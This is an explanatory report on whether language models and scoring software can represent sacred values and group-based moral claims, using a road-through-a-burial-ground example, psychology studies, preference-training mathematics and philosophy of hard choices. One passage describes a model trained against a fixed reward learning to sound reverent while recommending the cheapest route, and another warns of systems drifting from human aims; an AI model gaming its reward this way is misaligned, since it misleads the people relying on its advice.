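# Whether AI systems can represent sacred values and identity-based moral claims without oversimplifying them

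## What sacred values and identity-based moral claims are

A sacred value is a value that its holders will not exchange for money or any other ordinary good. An identity-based moral claim is a moral claim whose content or authority depends on membership of a group. Disputes about abortion, holy places, organ sales and national borders usually involve at least one of these, and often both. People ask language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text in reply to text) to explain such disputes and advise on them, and public bodies and firms use other software to score the options. Critics say that these systems oversimplify the values and claims involved. Whether they are right depends on what a simplified account would leave out, and most of what researchers know about that comes from studies of people.

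### Values that people will not trade

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave the standard definition of a sacred value in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000). They defined it as a value that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that members may not trade it for things of limited worth, or even compare it with them. Sacred values need not be religious, and the paper's examples include fundamentalist faith, racial equality and the libertarian commitment to individual autonomy. Tetlock and his colleagues also noted that the definition concerns what a community professes, which may not match people's actual choices.

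By sacred values, Tetlock and his co-authors had in mind cases where comparing is itself the offence. Someone who works out what a friendship is worth in dollars, for example, has already stopped behaving as a friend. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability, which the paper summarizes as "to compare is to destroy". Other things can be hard to compare without being sacred, such as apples and oranges, which shoppers choose between without doing anything wrong.

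They tested the idea on 228 people with a story about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, he can spend $1 million to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant, or spend it on equipment and salaries. In the other, he has one liver and must choose between two dying boys. Readers also learned what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. In the money version, average outrage on a seven-point scale was 1.51 when Robert saved Johnny quickly and 3.43 when he saved him after long thought. In the version with two boys, long thought instead lowered outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. So people judge how a decision is made as well as its outcome, which can be a problem for AI systems designed to weigh options.

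Groups differ in what they hold sacred. In another experiment, in the early 1990s, Tetlock and colleagues asked student political activists about buying and selling body parts, votes and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while the libertarians, of whom there were only twelve, were barely annoyed.

Scott Atran, an anthropologist, and Jeremy Ginges, a psychologist, extended the study of sacred values from the laboratory to wars. Their test is simpler than Tetlock's definition. A person holds a value as sacred if they would refuse to give it up for any benefit, however great. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) gives God's commandments as a religious example and the presumption of innocence as a secular one. A believer might refuse to work on the sabbath at any wage, and a judge might refuse to jail an untried suspect however many crimes it might prevent.

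*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Nearly everyone disliked the deals, but 46% of the settlers said that the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel, no matter what they gained by it, while the rest did not rule it out in extreme circumstances. When the researchers added money or another material benefit to a deal, people who held the issue sacred became angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal, while those who only had a strong preference became less hostile. Researchers call this the backfire effect, and it is the best evidence that a sacred value is not just a very strong preference.

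A value can become sacred within a few years. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, surveyed 1,418 Iranians online and found that 14% thought Iran should not give up nuclear energy whatever the benefits. The sample was young, educated and 83% male, so the result does not estimate the national share. Offering $40 billion, or threatening sanctions, made this minority expect more public anger at a deal. In a separate sample, almost the same share, 13%, gave the absolute answer about nuclear weapons, but the offers and threats did not backfire. People can therefore respond differently to offers and threats over two values that both count as sacred on a questionnaire, and a system that only records which values a group calls non-negotiable would miss this difference.

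### Taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs

Psychologists classify trade-offs by how many of the competing values are sacred. A routine trade-off is between two ordinary values. A taboo trade-off is between a sacred value and an ordinary one, such as a child's life and a hospital's budget. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values.

The story of Robert was used to measure what onlookers think, while Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) asked how the choice feels to the person making it. In their first experiment, 84 students at the University of Zurich each read a taboo, a tragic and a routine dilemma and rated how difficult it was to choose. One taboo dilemma put the student in charge of a village that had to choose between flood protection and a facelift for the village square. In a tragic one, the alternative to flood protection was a training scheme for unemployed teenagers. The routine dilemma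 was a choice between a job with more pay and a job with more holiday. The students also rated how strongly they felt that each option should not be traded off, so that the researchers could check that the dilemmas worked as intended.

The holiday was a problem in the first experiment because students rated it almost as sacred as the options in the tragic dilemmas. A second experiment, with 130 students, improved the wording and asked them to rate sacredness before they knew the two options would conflict. The averages were as follows:

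| | Taboo | Routine | Tragic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, first experiment (1–7) | 2.34 | 2.89 | 5.25 |
| Difficulty, second experiment (1–7) | 3.11 | 3.77 | 4.64 |
| Negative feeling, first experiment (1–7) | 3.28 | 2.90 | 4.75 |
| Negative feeling, second experiment (1–5) | 2.07 | 1.86 | 2.74 |

Students found tragic choices hardest and taboo choices easiest, even easier than choosing a job. They also found taboo choices somewhat more unpleasant than routine ones, though in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) had reported the same combination of bad feeling and little need for thought in *What's bad is easy*. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that taboo choices are easy because a single sacred value is reason enough to decide, which isn't the case when two sacred values conflict.

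That may be right, but the dilemmas do not prove it. Choosing between flood protection and new paving is easy for almost anyone, including someone who compares everything on a single scale and puts a high value on preventing drownings. In the first experiment, almost all the students chose flood protection. People may find a choice easy because they refuse to weigh the options or because one option matters far more to them, and a difficulty rating does not distinguish between these reasons. The same ambiguity arises when researchers give the test to language models.

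The same trade-off can also be of different types for different people. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes the abortion debate as a divide between people who hold a woman's right to choose sacred and people who hold a fetus's right to life sacred. To an outsider, this is a tragic trade-off because two sacred values conflict. But a committed member of either camp may see one sacred value opposed by something much less important, and find the choice easy. An even-handed summary that describes both camps as facing a painful dilemma would be wrong about many people in each.

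### Claims that rest on belonging to a group

Suppose a county plans a road across an old burial ground, and the people whose ancestors lie there object. Their objection may contain three different claims.

One is that nobody may disturb the ground, for any sum. This is a claim about what the group holds sacred, and outsiders can check it by asking members. The result is usually a proportion, as it was with the settlers, and it depends on how the question is asked. Di Battista, Pivetti and colleagues (2020), in *Omission and Compromise*, studied which moral concerns Italians would refuse to neglect for money. They first tried an American questionnaire on 23 students. It included items such as kicking a dog in the head, which the students regarded as plain cruelty or crime, and cursing the country's founders, which meant little to people who are not very nationalistic. So the researchers wrote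 a new scale. Among 224 Italians, people on the left and in the centre were less willing to compromise on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity. People in the centre and on the right refused to compromise on those last three more often than people on the left did.

A second claim might be that the county's map is wrong, and that families still tend graves outside the marked boundary. Here the objectors' membership in the group matters because it gives them evidence, much as a woman who wears a headscarf to work is well placed to know how a dress code burdens her. Outsiders can learn these things too, but mostly by listening to someone who was there. A survey of the group's values would not reveal them.

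The objectors may also point out that the county moved its last road to spare a golf course. That complaint is about standing, or whose losses the county treats as important. More compensation would not answer it, but an apology might. The peace-deal experiments support this. Some participants read a version in which the other side made a symbolic concession with no material value, such as an Israeli apology for wrongs done to the Palestinians or a Palestinian acknowledgement of the Jewish people's historic right to the land. Ginges and colleagues found that such concessions cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half among Palestinian students who held the disputed issue sacred. Among settlers who held it sacred, the odds of intense support for violence were about a quarter as high with the concession as without it. The deals were hypothetical, but politicians on both sides talked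 in the same way. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told the researchers in 2006 that negotiation over the right of return could follow if Israel would first "apologize for our tragedy in 1948".

Some people experience identity fusion, in which their sense of self becomes one with a group or its cause, so that an attack on the group feels like an attack on them. Researchers often measure fusion by showing participants pictures of a small circle, representing "me", and a large circle, representing the group, and asking them to choose how far the two overlap. According to Atran, people who choose complete overlap think and behave differently from those who choose any other picture, including the next closest. He calls a person who is fused with a group and shares its sacred values a devoted actor. In Iraq, his team found that fighters from ISIS and from the PKK, a secular Kurdish movement, were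 more likely to be devoted actors than regular soldiers or militiamen were.

A moral conviction is a feeling about right and wrong that forms a core part of a person. People refuse to compromise on moral convictions, as they do on sacred values, but a sacred value gets its authority from a moral community, whereas a moral conviction holds for the individual whatever the community thinks. For example, some Americans opposed the torture of suspected terrorists when most Americans accepted it.

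Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021), in *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, measured fusion, sacred values and moral convictions in the same people, in three studies on gun rights and three on abortion. The measures overlapped considerably, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.58 in the first study (291 Americans). But when the researchers analyzed all three together, fusion was consistently the best predictor of whether people said they were willing to fight and die for the cause. They also found no sign that combining fusion with a sacred value adds anything beyond the two separate effects, which is slightly at odds with the emphasis on devoted actors. The two findings may both be true, because these participants were answering online surveys while Atran's were at war.

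An AI system can list a group's values correctly and still leave out how its members hold them. Two people may both say that abortion is wrong whatever the benefits. If one person's identity is fused with a movement and the other reached the view alone and against her family, the same argument will not persuade both.

### What it means to represent a value, and what flattening is

"Represent" has at least three senses in this debate, and people on opposite sides often use different ones.

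Representing a value can mean describing it, in this case by saying what the burial ground means to the people who object and why money is the wrong answer. Members of the group can check and correct a description. Representing a value can also mean giving it a place in a decision, as when software ranks possible routes for the road. It then matters how the calculation treats the value, for instance whether a large enough saving in travel time would outweigh the graves. Finally, it can mean speaking for the people who hold the value, as an elected councillor or a lawyer does. Accuracy is not enough for that, because a stranger who described the objectors' view perfectly would still have no right to settle with the county on their behalf.

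Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the others. A language model might explain well why the burial ground is sacred and then recommend the cheapest route. A planning tool might protect the burial ground completely by excluding it, yet contain no description of it beyond a shaded area on a map.

Every summary leaves things out, and nobody could use one that did not. Flattening is the narrower fault of losing moral structure or variety. It takes four forms:

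- pricing a sacred value, for example entering the burial ground as a cost of $2 million, to set against the cost of a bridge;
- erasing differences within a group, as in the statement that settlers regard the land as non-negotiable, when 46% of the sample did;
- exaggerating differences between groups. American liberals and conservatives can look like opposites on what money may buy, but asked how keen they were to join a campaign against the sale of adoption rights, the student activists in Tetlock's study averaged 5.02 and 4.97 out of 7;
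- leaving a value out, which happens when a form has boxes for noise, cost and travel time and none for the dead.

A related fault is misportrayal, which is describing a group as outsiders see it instead of as its members describe themselves. It can produce either of the two middle forms in the list.

Avoiding one of these faults can lead to another. A tool that marks the burial ground as untouchable avoids putting a price on it, but may leave out the members who would accept a respectful reburial. A model that emphasizes disagreement within the group may lead the county's planners to think that nobody really minds.

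### How the systems work

Developers first train a language model on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. After each guess, a procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. At this stage, the model can continue a sermon or a price list equally well. Developers then train it on examples of helpful replies so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them.

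Preference training comes next. Raters see two or more answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. In the classic version, developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a single number. They set the numbers so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Equal rewards mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that about 73% of choices should go to A, and a lead of two points about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model towards answers that earn higher rewards. There are variants. Some methods drop the reward model and work from the comparisons directly, and some developers have another AI system do part of the rating, following written principles.

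In this basic form, the data show only which answer raters preferred, not why. One rater may reject an answer because it put a price on a grave, and another because it was too long, but the training procedure treats both rejections the same way.

A decision-support tool is software that scores, ranks or summarises options for a person who makes the decision. Hospitals, courts and planning departments use such tools. A common design gives each option a mark on several criteria, multiplies each mark by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are positive and the marks have no upper limit, a high enough mark on one criterion can make up for a low mark on any other. Designers can add rules that exclude an option whatever its score. Some tools now contain a language model, and people also use ordinary chatbots for the same job.

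### Where the positions part

The broadest criticism is that scoring and preference training treat everything as tradeable, because both produce a number on a single scale. Others reply that a value nobody will trade can still be modelled, because mathematics can represent values that no amount of anything else can outweigh. The two sides disagree partly about what formal methods can express and partly about the factual question of whether existing systems treat taboo and tragic choices differently.

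Others respond by questioning the values themselves. Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) reported that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. If people compromise on sacred values that easily, a system that weighs those values may reflect what its users do more closely than what they say. Some would go further and doubt that such values deserve protection at all. Sloman's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* begins with Paul Hill, who believed abortion was murder and killed a doctor and the doctor's bodyguard. The factual question is how often people compromise when the stakes are real, and on which values.

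Another objection is that a model cannot speak for a group, however well it describes one. This is partly a question of authority, which experiments cannot settle. It is also a question of whether models accurately describe what members of a group believe, including their disagreements, or give an outsider's picture of them.

Advocates of pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve or express several moral views instead of one, think much of the trouble comes from forcing everyone's values into a single set of answers. They propose keeping the views separate. It is unclear how well their designs do this outside a demonstration, and whether people who use these systems for advice, planning or mediation end up with a better or worse understanding of what the other side holds sacred.

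## The argument that scores and preference training put a price on everything

Take the road and the burial ground again, this time with invented numbers. The road can run straight through the burial ground or go round it, and the county's planning software gives each route a value

V = w_s·s + w_m·m,

where s is 1 if the burial ground survives and 0 if it does not, m is the money saved (or, with a minus sign, spent) in millions of dollars, and w_s and w_m are the weights on the site and the money. Suppose the county sets w_s at 10 and w_m at 1. The straight road destroys the site and costs nothing extra, so its value is 0. A detour that costs 4 million has a value of 10 − 4 = 6, and the software recommends it. If the detour costs 11 million, its value is 10 − 11 = −1, and the software recommends the road through the graves. The recommendation changes at 10 million, which is w_s divided by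 w_m. Nobody at the county entered a price for the burial ground, but the weights fix one all the same.

A bigger weight only raises the price at which the software would recommend building on the site. With w_s at 1,000, the site would be safe until the detour cost a billion dollars, which may be more than any detour could cost. Critics would still object to how the software reached its answer. When the detour cost $4 million, the software recommended it because 10 is more than 4, a comparison the families refuse to make. A planner who told them that protecting their ancestors had scored six points higher than saving the money could expect the kind of anger that readers felt at the hospital director who thought for a long time before saving Johnny.

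*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in the training of language models. When developers add up separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, a high score on one can hide a serious violation of the other. The paper also briefly mentions a less obvious fault of weighted sums, which is that some compromises can never win, whatever the weights. Suppose the full detour costs 10 million, and a third route costs 5 million and spares 40% of the graves. With w_m at 1, the third route beats the straight road only if w_s is above 12.5, and it beats the full detour only if w_s is below about 8.3, so no weight lets it beat both. Yet no other route is both cheaper and easier on the graves, and the families and the county might well settle on it in talks.

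Real systems use sums like these. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) describes how a self-driving car picks its path. Many times on each journey, the software scores the possible paths on safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, adds up the weighted scores and takes the best. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios until the car drives well. This tuning sets an exchange rate between safety and progress as a by-product, and nobody claims that the result is a considered judgement about how to share risk between passengers and pedestrians.

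Wang's other example is the sharing of donated livers in the United States. One possible rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital, so the penalty sets how much extra urgency makes up for a longer journey. Here, though, the researchers simulated hundreds of versions of the rules, reported how each would affect total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance, and left the choice between the best versions to policymakers. The rule still contained an exchange rate, but people could see and argue about it.

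### What preference training keeps from a comparison

In preference training nobody sets weights by hand, because the rewards come from raters' choices. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common assumption about the raters is that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value to them. With two answers, A and B, and a standard amount of random error, this gives

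P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

which is the formula from the previous section. It is known as the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Turned round, it shows what the developers learn from a set of comparisons. If a share p of the raters chose A, the gap between the two rewards is

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose 80% of raters choose the answer that recommends the detour, because they would refuse to build over graves at any price. The gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. It would be the same if 80% had chosen the detour for its nicer views, because the gap depends only on how many raters chose each answer, not on how firmly they hold to their choice. Even if 99% refused at any price, the gap would be only about 4.6.

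The formula can also create a price that no rater has in mind. Suppose a planner asks a model to choose between the straight road, a short detour costing 4 million and a long one costing 11 million. As before, 80% of raters prefer either detour to the road, whatever it costs, and the other 20% prefer the road. Between the two detours, 90% choose the cheaper one. No three rewards can fit these answers. The comparisons with the road require each detour's reward to be 1.39 higher than the road's, which would make the detours' rewards equal, but the comparison between the detours requires the cheaper one's reward to be higher by ln 9, or about 2.20. If the raters make each comparison equally often, the best-fitting rewards imply that about 90% would choose the short detour over the road and about 70% would choose the long one, when the true figure is 80% for both. A developer who looked at the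 rewards would wrongly think that raters became more willing to accept the road as the cost of avoiding it rose.

This happens because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that all raters share the same rewards and differ only through random error. That assumption is reasonable when people are judging which of two summaries is clearer, but it poorly describes a dispute in which 80% of people follow one principle and 20% another.

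An even split is harder still to interpret. When half the raters choose each answer, the gap is ln 1, or zero. The raters may be indifferent, they may care a great deal but see no way to rank the two answers, or half may hold one thing sacred and half another, as in the abortion debate. In each case, training favours neither answer, so a small advantage in layout or length could decide which one users see. That would not matter to people who were indifferent, but it would be a bad way to settle a conflict between two sacred values.

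Spizzirri (2026) similarly argues in *The Specification Trap* that a single recorded choice looks the same whether the rater acted on deep conviction or on a whim. Developers sometimes make this problem worse by removing the comparisons that raters disagree on. Bao and colleagues warn that this teaches models to imitate a consensus that does not exist.

### Choices in which neither option is better

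The argument so far has been about people with firm preferences that a formula records badly. There is also a separate philosophical argument about people who have no preference to record.

Two values are incommensurable when no common scale can measure both. Goodman (2021) explains in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that this alone doesn't make a choice hard. No unit measures both the pleasure of watching television and the pleasure of falling in love, but few people would hesitate between them. Goodman draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks a choice is hard when its options are on a par, meaning that people can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

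Chang's example is a choice between desserts where only taste matters. Someone tries an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither better than the other, but finds that whipped cream improves the pie. If the pie and the sorbet were equally good, the pie with cream would have to be better than the sorbet. But she may still find neither better, in which case the original pie and the sorbet were not equally good. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument.

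No set of numbers can reproduce the woman's judgements. If neither dessert scores higher, their scores are equal, so anything that scores higher than the plain pie must also score higher than the sorbet. Parity is therefore a problem for any system that scores its options.

Chang argues that the woman has tasted both desserts and is the authority on her own tastes, so her difficulty isn't that she doesn't know which she likes more. A minority of philosophers still think that every hard choice results from ignorance. Chang also argues that the desserts can be compared, because people faced with such choices often reach a reasoned decision, which would be impossible if there were nothing to compare. *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2023) defends her on this point.

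The small-improvement argument also shows what a developer could learn by asking raters more than once. Suppose raters split evenly between answers A and B, and someone then makes A slightly better:

| Raters | Split at first | Learned gap | After A improves slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between A and B | 50–50 | 0 | Nearly all choose A |
| See A and B as on a par | 50–50 | 0 | The split hardly changes |
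| Half hold A sacred, half B | 50–50 | 0 | The split does not change |

The extra comparison identifies the indifferent raters. To distinguish people with a sacred value from people who saw the options as on a par, a developer could ask the same people the same question a week later. Those with a sacred value should repeat their choice, while the others might not. An even split is therefore ambiguous mainly because it comes from a single question. The added questions would still not reliably separate people who are unsure from people who find two options on a par, because both groups can behave the same way.

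Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from arguments like Chang's that a single reward can at best approximate what people prefer. Their example is someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them, and they cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences. They still think that learning rewards from people's choices suits narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. Choosing a road surface is probably one such task.

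They also raise a problem that affects the burial ground more directly. The usual kind of reward depends only on the present state of the world and the action taken in it. If the county promised the families that it would leave the site alone, building there is worse than building on land it made no promise about. A reward can reflect this difference only if the designer included the promise in the description of the present state. Many sacred values depend on history in this way. The burial ground, for example, is sacred because of who lies there and what people have promised to do for them.

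### Recognizing and resolving a hard choice

Goodman takes the argument furthest. Machine learning needs an objective function, a formula that gives every result a single number, and he argues that no such formula can represent options on a par. He concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices and should not try. People resolve them by committing to one option, which gives them a reason they did not have before.

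He applies this to fairness in hiring software. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of a fair algorithm, and a mathematical proof shows that some of the most attractive ones are generally incompatible. Somebody has to choose a definition before the software can run. Likewise, somebody at the county has to decide whether to enter the burial ground as a cost, because the software cannot.

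Wang agrees with much of this but thinks that Goodman and Chang say too little about how AI systems work. He defines a hard choice as one in which a person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. (He calls such options incommensurable, but this report uses the word in its older sense, for values without a common scale.) His example is a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. The student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother. The choice would have remained hard even if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be.

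Wang argues that AI agents with several objectives cannot identify such choices. An agent that adds up weighted scores always finds that one option scores higher or that the two tie, so it cannot register a third possibility. Some designers instead use Pareto methods, which discard an option only if another is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. If a detour costs money and saves the graves, a Pareto method keeps both the detour and the straight road, whether the detour costs 10 million dollars or one dollar. Almost anyone would find the one-dollar case easy, but the method does not distinguish it from a hard choice. It also does not distinguish a hard choice from indifference. If a shopper would be equally happy with three apples and four oranges or with one apple and seven oranges, the method keeps both options there too.

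He thinks this failure causes three problems, which he calls blockage, untrustworthiness and unreliability. Blockage occurs when people's values cannot be weighed in an exact ratio. Suppose a panel of experts is certain that speed and fairness both matter in allocating organs and that no precise ratio between them is correct. An agent that needs a precise ratio cannot follow the panel's view. Untrustworthiness concerns how people see the agent. If Sartre's student had found his choice easy, others might have wondered what was wrong with him, and they might feel the same about a machine that never finds anything hard.

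The unreliability problem is that training data often record what someone chose but not how they came to choose it. Someone who books a holiday in Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it at random, or started without a preference and formed one by thinking it over. The booking does not distinguish these cases, so a system cannot learn the difference from it. Wang accepts that developers could in principle train a system on examples people had labelled as hard choices. He doubts this would work in practice, because most people do not distinguish a hard choice from uncertainty or indifference, and a small group of experts who did would not be representative.

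These problems are serious for tragic trade-offs, where people may have no preference, but much less so for taboo trade-offs. Someone who would not sell the burial ground at any price has a very strong preference. In the Zurich experiments, students found taboo choices easier than choosing a job. Wang himself notes that moral theories with a strict order of priority avoid the blockage problem because they contain no hard choices. Sacred values are also easier to label. Survey researchers have asked thousands of people whether they would give something up for any benefit, however great, without first teaching them philosophy. The answers have limits, as the Iranian survey showed, but a developer could collect them.

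Parity is also different from disagreement. The two sides of the abortion debate can be deadlocked without anyone being torn. Chang's theory is about one person's choice. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) extend it to groups with different interests and unequal power, and argue that choosing what a system optimizes is political in that setting. They want developers to give the people affected a way to object and to treat their dissent as a sign that the specification may need to change. This describes identity-based moral claims better than the dessert example does, because the families at the burial ground have already made up their minds about the road. They disagree with the county and want a say in how it weighs their loss.

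Wang also argues that AI agents could not resolve hard choices even if they learned to identify them. He thinks a group of reward models with slightly different weights might be able to identify them. Resolving a hard choice, as he uses the term, means deliberating until one has a preference. The student who decides to fight has changed what matters most to him. An AI agent can pick an option at random, but no known method lets it revise its own aims as a person does. Some systems modify their own rewards, but only within limits that human designers have set. Wang doesn't try to prove any of this and says he is relying on expert opinion.

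It is not clear that anyone should want an agent to do it. Wang himself warns that a system that can change its aims may drift away from what people want, and that its decisions will be harder to explain. He adds that people may want to keep some choices between values for themselves. Chang would have the machine stop and wait for a person. Wang points out that this would be dangerous in a fast-moving car. A county planning a road, however, has months to decide. In disputes over sacred values, there is often time to ask the people concerned, and they usually expect to be asked. A system that can recognize a tragic trade-off and hand it over to a person would therefore meet most of the need, and the identification problem matters more here than the resolution problem.

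### Values that change and choices that cannot wait

Another reply to the critics is that a system can hold several values at once without putting them on one scale. Spizzirri accepts this but thinks it only postpones the difficulty, because the system eventually has to act. It can then apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and he finds none of these satisfactory as a general solution. He thinks Constitutional AI, a method that trains models to follow a list of written principles, has the same problem, because a list that tells a model to be both helpful and harmless describes a conflict without settling it.

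Spizzirri also argues that records of what people choose cannot establish what they ought to choose, and that any fixed description of values goes out of date, partly because AI systems change the world they operate in. For example, a developer might define consent as a user's explicit approval, and the definition might work well until people trust an assistant so much that they approve whatever it suggests. Sacred values can change too. Iran's nuclear programme became sacred to some Iranians within a few years, so a system with a fixed list of the country's sacred values would have missed it. Spizzirri therefore objects to any specification that has stopped changing, though he acknowledges that he has not proved that every fixed design must fail.

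The point about action applies equally to people, which weakens it. A county council choosing a route also has to act. If it votes to spare the burial ground, nobody would infer that the councillors had put even a hidden price on it, because they may have followed a rule that graves come first. Spizzirri's three options leave out rules of this kind, which many people with sacred values say they follow. His argument is stronger for tragic trade-offs, where both sides can appeal to such a rule.

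Allan McCay expects the problem to slow the automation of some kinds of work. In *Apples and oranges* (2025), he argues that legal work is full of choices between things as different as justice and efficiency. A system that cannot handle such choices rationally might excel at other tasks and still fall short of superintelligence. He calls this "superishintelligence". But in his 2026 post *An incommensurability benchmark*, he accepts that models may improve and calls for a standard test to show whether they do. Goodman, by contrast, thinks philosophy alone can establish that some choices are beyond AI.

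In a small test, Bao and colleagues wrote 91 requests in which values conflicted, legitimate groups disagreed or the model lacked information it needed, and collected 364 answers from four current models. Only 13.7% of the answers, about 50, identified the difficulty and dealt with it properly. Counting partial successes raised the figure to 27.2%. Some of the failures were reasonable mainstream answers that merged the positions of groups that disagreed.

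Those figures are low, but they are weak evidence about sacred values because the requests were artificial and many concerned matters such as computer security or missing facts. The researchers present the test as a demonstration, not a measure of how often models fail in ordinary use. The test also does not show why the models failed. A model might ignore a disagreement because its reward was a single number, because raters preferred confident answers, or because the request did not make the disagreement obvious.

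### From a single reward to what a model can say

The strongest version of the criticism is that preference training reduces every answer to one number, so the trained model cannot express a value that has no price. Something like this is true of the county's planning software, because it can respond to the burial ground only through V, which contains a price.

For a language model, the conclusion does not follow. The reward is a mark for a whole answer, and a model's answer can be marked without pricing what it discusses, just as a teacher can grade an essay on the sanctity of life without putting a price on life. The answer can also contain anything that words can express. Suppose a planner asks whether saving 11 million dollars would justify building over the graves. The model could answer yes, or it could answer no because the graves are worth more than 11 million. It could also answer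 that the families do not regard the graves as something to buy or sell, that a bigger offer might insult them, and that the county should talk to them before choosing a route. If raters like this third answer best, it gets the highest reward, and training makes the model more likely to write it.

The critics partly accept this. Wang says his argument may not apply directly to language models, because they predict text rather than choose between real options. He adds that an advanced model, asked about a hard choice, can describe it as hard and explain why. He does not count this as identifying a hard choice, since the model may only be predicting what people would say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that models learn the meaning of many moral concepts from their training text. That text includes many sermons, laments and court judgments, and models are trained on it before any rater sees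 their answers. In 2024, however, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubted that models could reason reliably with complex moral concepts.

The critics' conclusion also requires that raters mark down answers which treat a value as beyond price, or that training on their choices removes what the model learned earlier. Either could be true. Raters in a hurry may prefer a firm recommendation to advice about talking to the families. Spizzirri describes another risk, that a model trained hard against a fixed reward finds answers that score well but lack the quality the raters wanted. Such a model might learn to sound reverent about burial grounds and then recommend the cheapest route. The mathematics of rewards cannot settle these claims, because they are about how particular models turn out. A good test would compare the same model before and after preference training. Bao and colleagues tested only finished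 models, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the training.

Mathematically, preference training need not lead to a price. When each request offers only two answers, the rewards can fit a refusal that stays equally strong as the cost rises. If 80% of raters reject the road whether the detour costs 4 million, 11 million or a billion, the gap between the two answers' rewards can stay at 1.39 at all three costs. A system that always gives the answer with the higher reward will then protect the site however much the detour costs.

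But suppose only 20% of raters hold the site sacred, and the rest would rather save the money. The gap is then 1.39 in the other direction, and the same system recommends the road every time, even if the detour costs very little. The families lose because they are outnumbered among the raters, which is closer to losing a vote than to being offered a price. This may be the more common danger, since groups that make identity-based claims are often small. Raising the weight on burial grounds in general would still leave out these families' reasons for objecting.

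## The argument that a value which cannot be traded can still be modelled

The county's planning software puts a price on the burial ground because it uses a weighted sum, which lets a large enough saving make up for any loss. People who think mathematics can represent sacred values see this as a problem with the weighted sum, because some other formulas don't allow that trade-off. They can offer the county several other ways to choose a route.

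### Rules that no saving can overturn

The simplest model is a hard constraint. The software discards every route that disturbs the graves and picks the cheapest of the rest. It recommends the detour at 4 million dollars, at 11 million and at a billion, without comparing graves with money. The county still bears the cost of the detour, as an economist might point out, but that cost is not a price for the site, because no larger saving would change the recommendation.

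A constraint only separates allowed routes from forbidden ones. It forbids a route that spares 40% of the graves just as it forbids one that spares none. If a river and a cliff leave no way round the site, the software can't recommend any route, although the families would surely care whether the road destroyed five graves or fifty.

Lexical priority can deal with such differences. It is a ranking in which any difference in the first value outweighs every difference in the second, much as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this into a method for programs that learn by trial and error to earn rewards. Given several rewards ranked by importance, the program learns to earn as much of the first as it can on average, then chooses, among the ways of doing that, the one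 that earns the most of the second, and so on. The paper's motivating example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put protecting humans before obeying them.

For the county, the first reward would be the share of graves that survive, and the second would be the money saved. The full detour then ranks above the compromise route, which ranks above the straight road, and cost matters only between routes that spare the same share of graves. The compromise can never rank first while a full detour exists, even if the families and the county would both accept the compromise.

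With a handful of routes, an ordinary sum with a very large weight can reproduce this ranking, but this does not work in general. If the share of graves saved can be any number from 0 to 1, each share needs its own stretch of the number line to hold all the possible costs. The stretches cannot overlap, and there are too many shares for them all to fit.

Training a program to follow the rule over many steps is harder than stating it. According to *LPPG-RL* (2025), a designer could find all the best compromises between the goals and then search them for the one that respects the priorities, but this takes too much computing as the number of goals grows. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier lexical methods as rules of thumb without guarantees, some of which never reached their intended goal. However, *Lexicographic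 Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* had offered proofs that its algorithms settle on an answer. This dispute does not affect a county comparing five routes, which can apply the rule in a spreadsheet.

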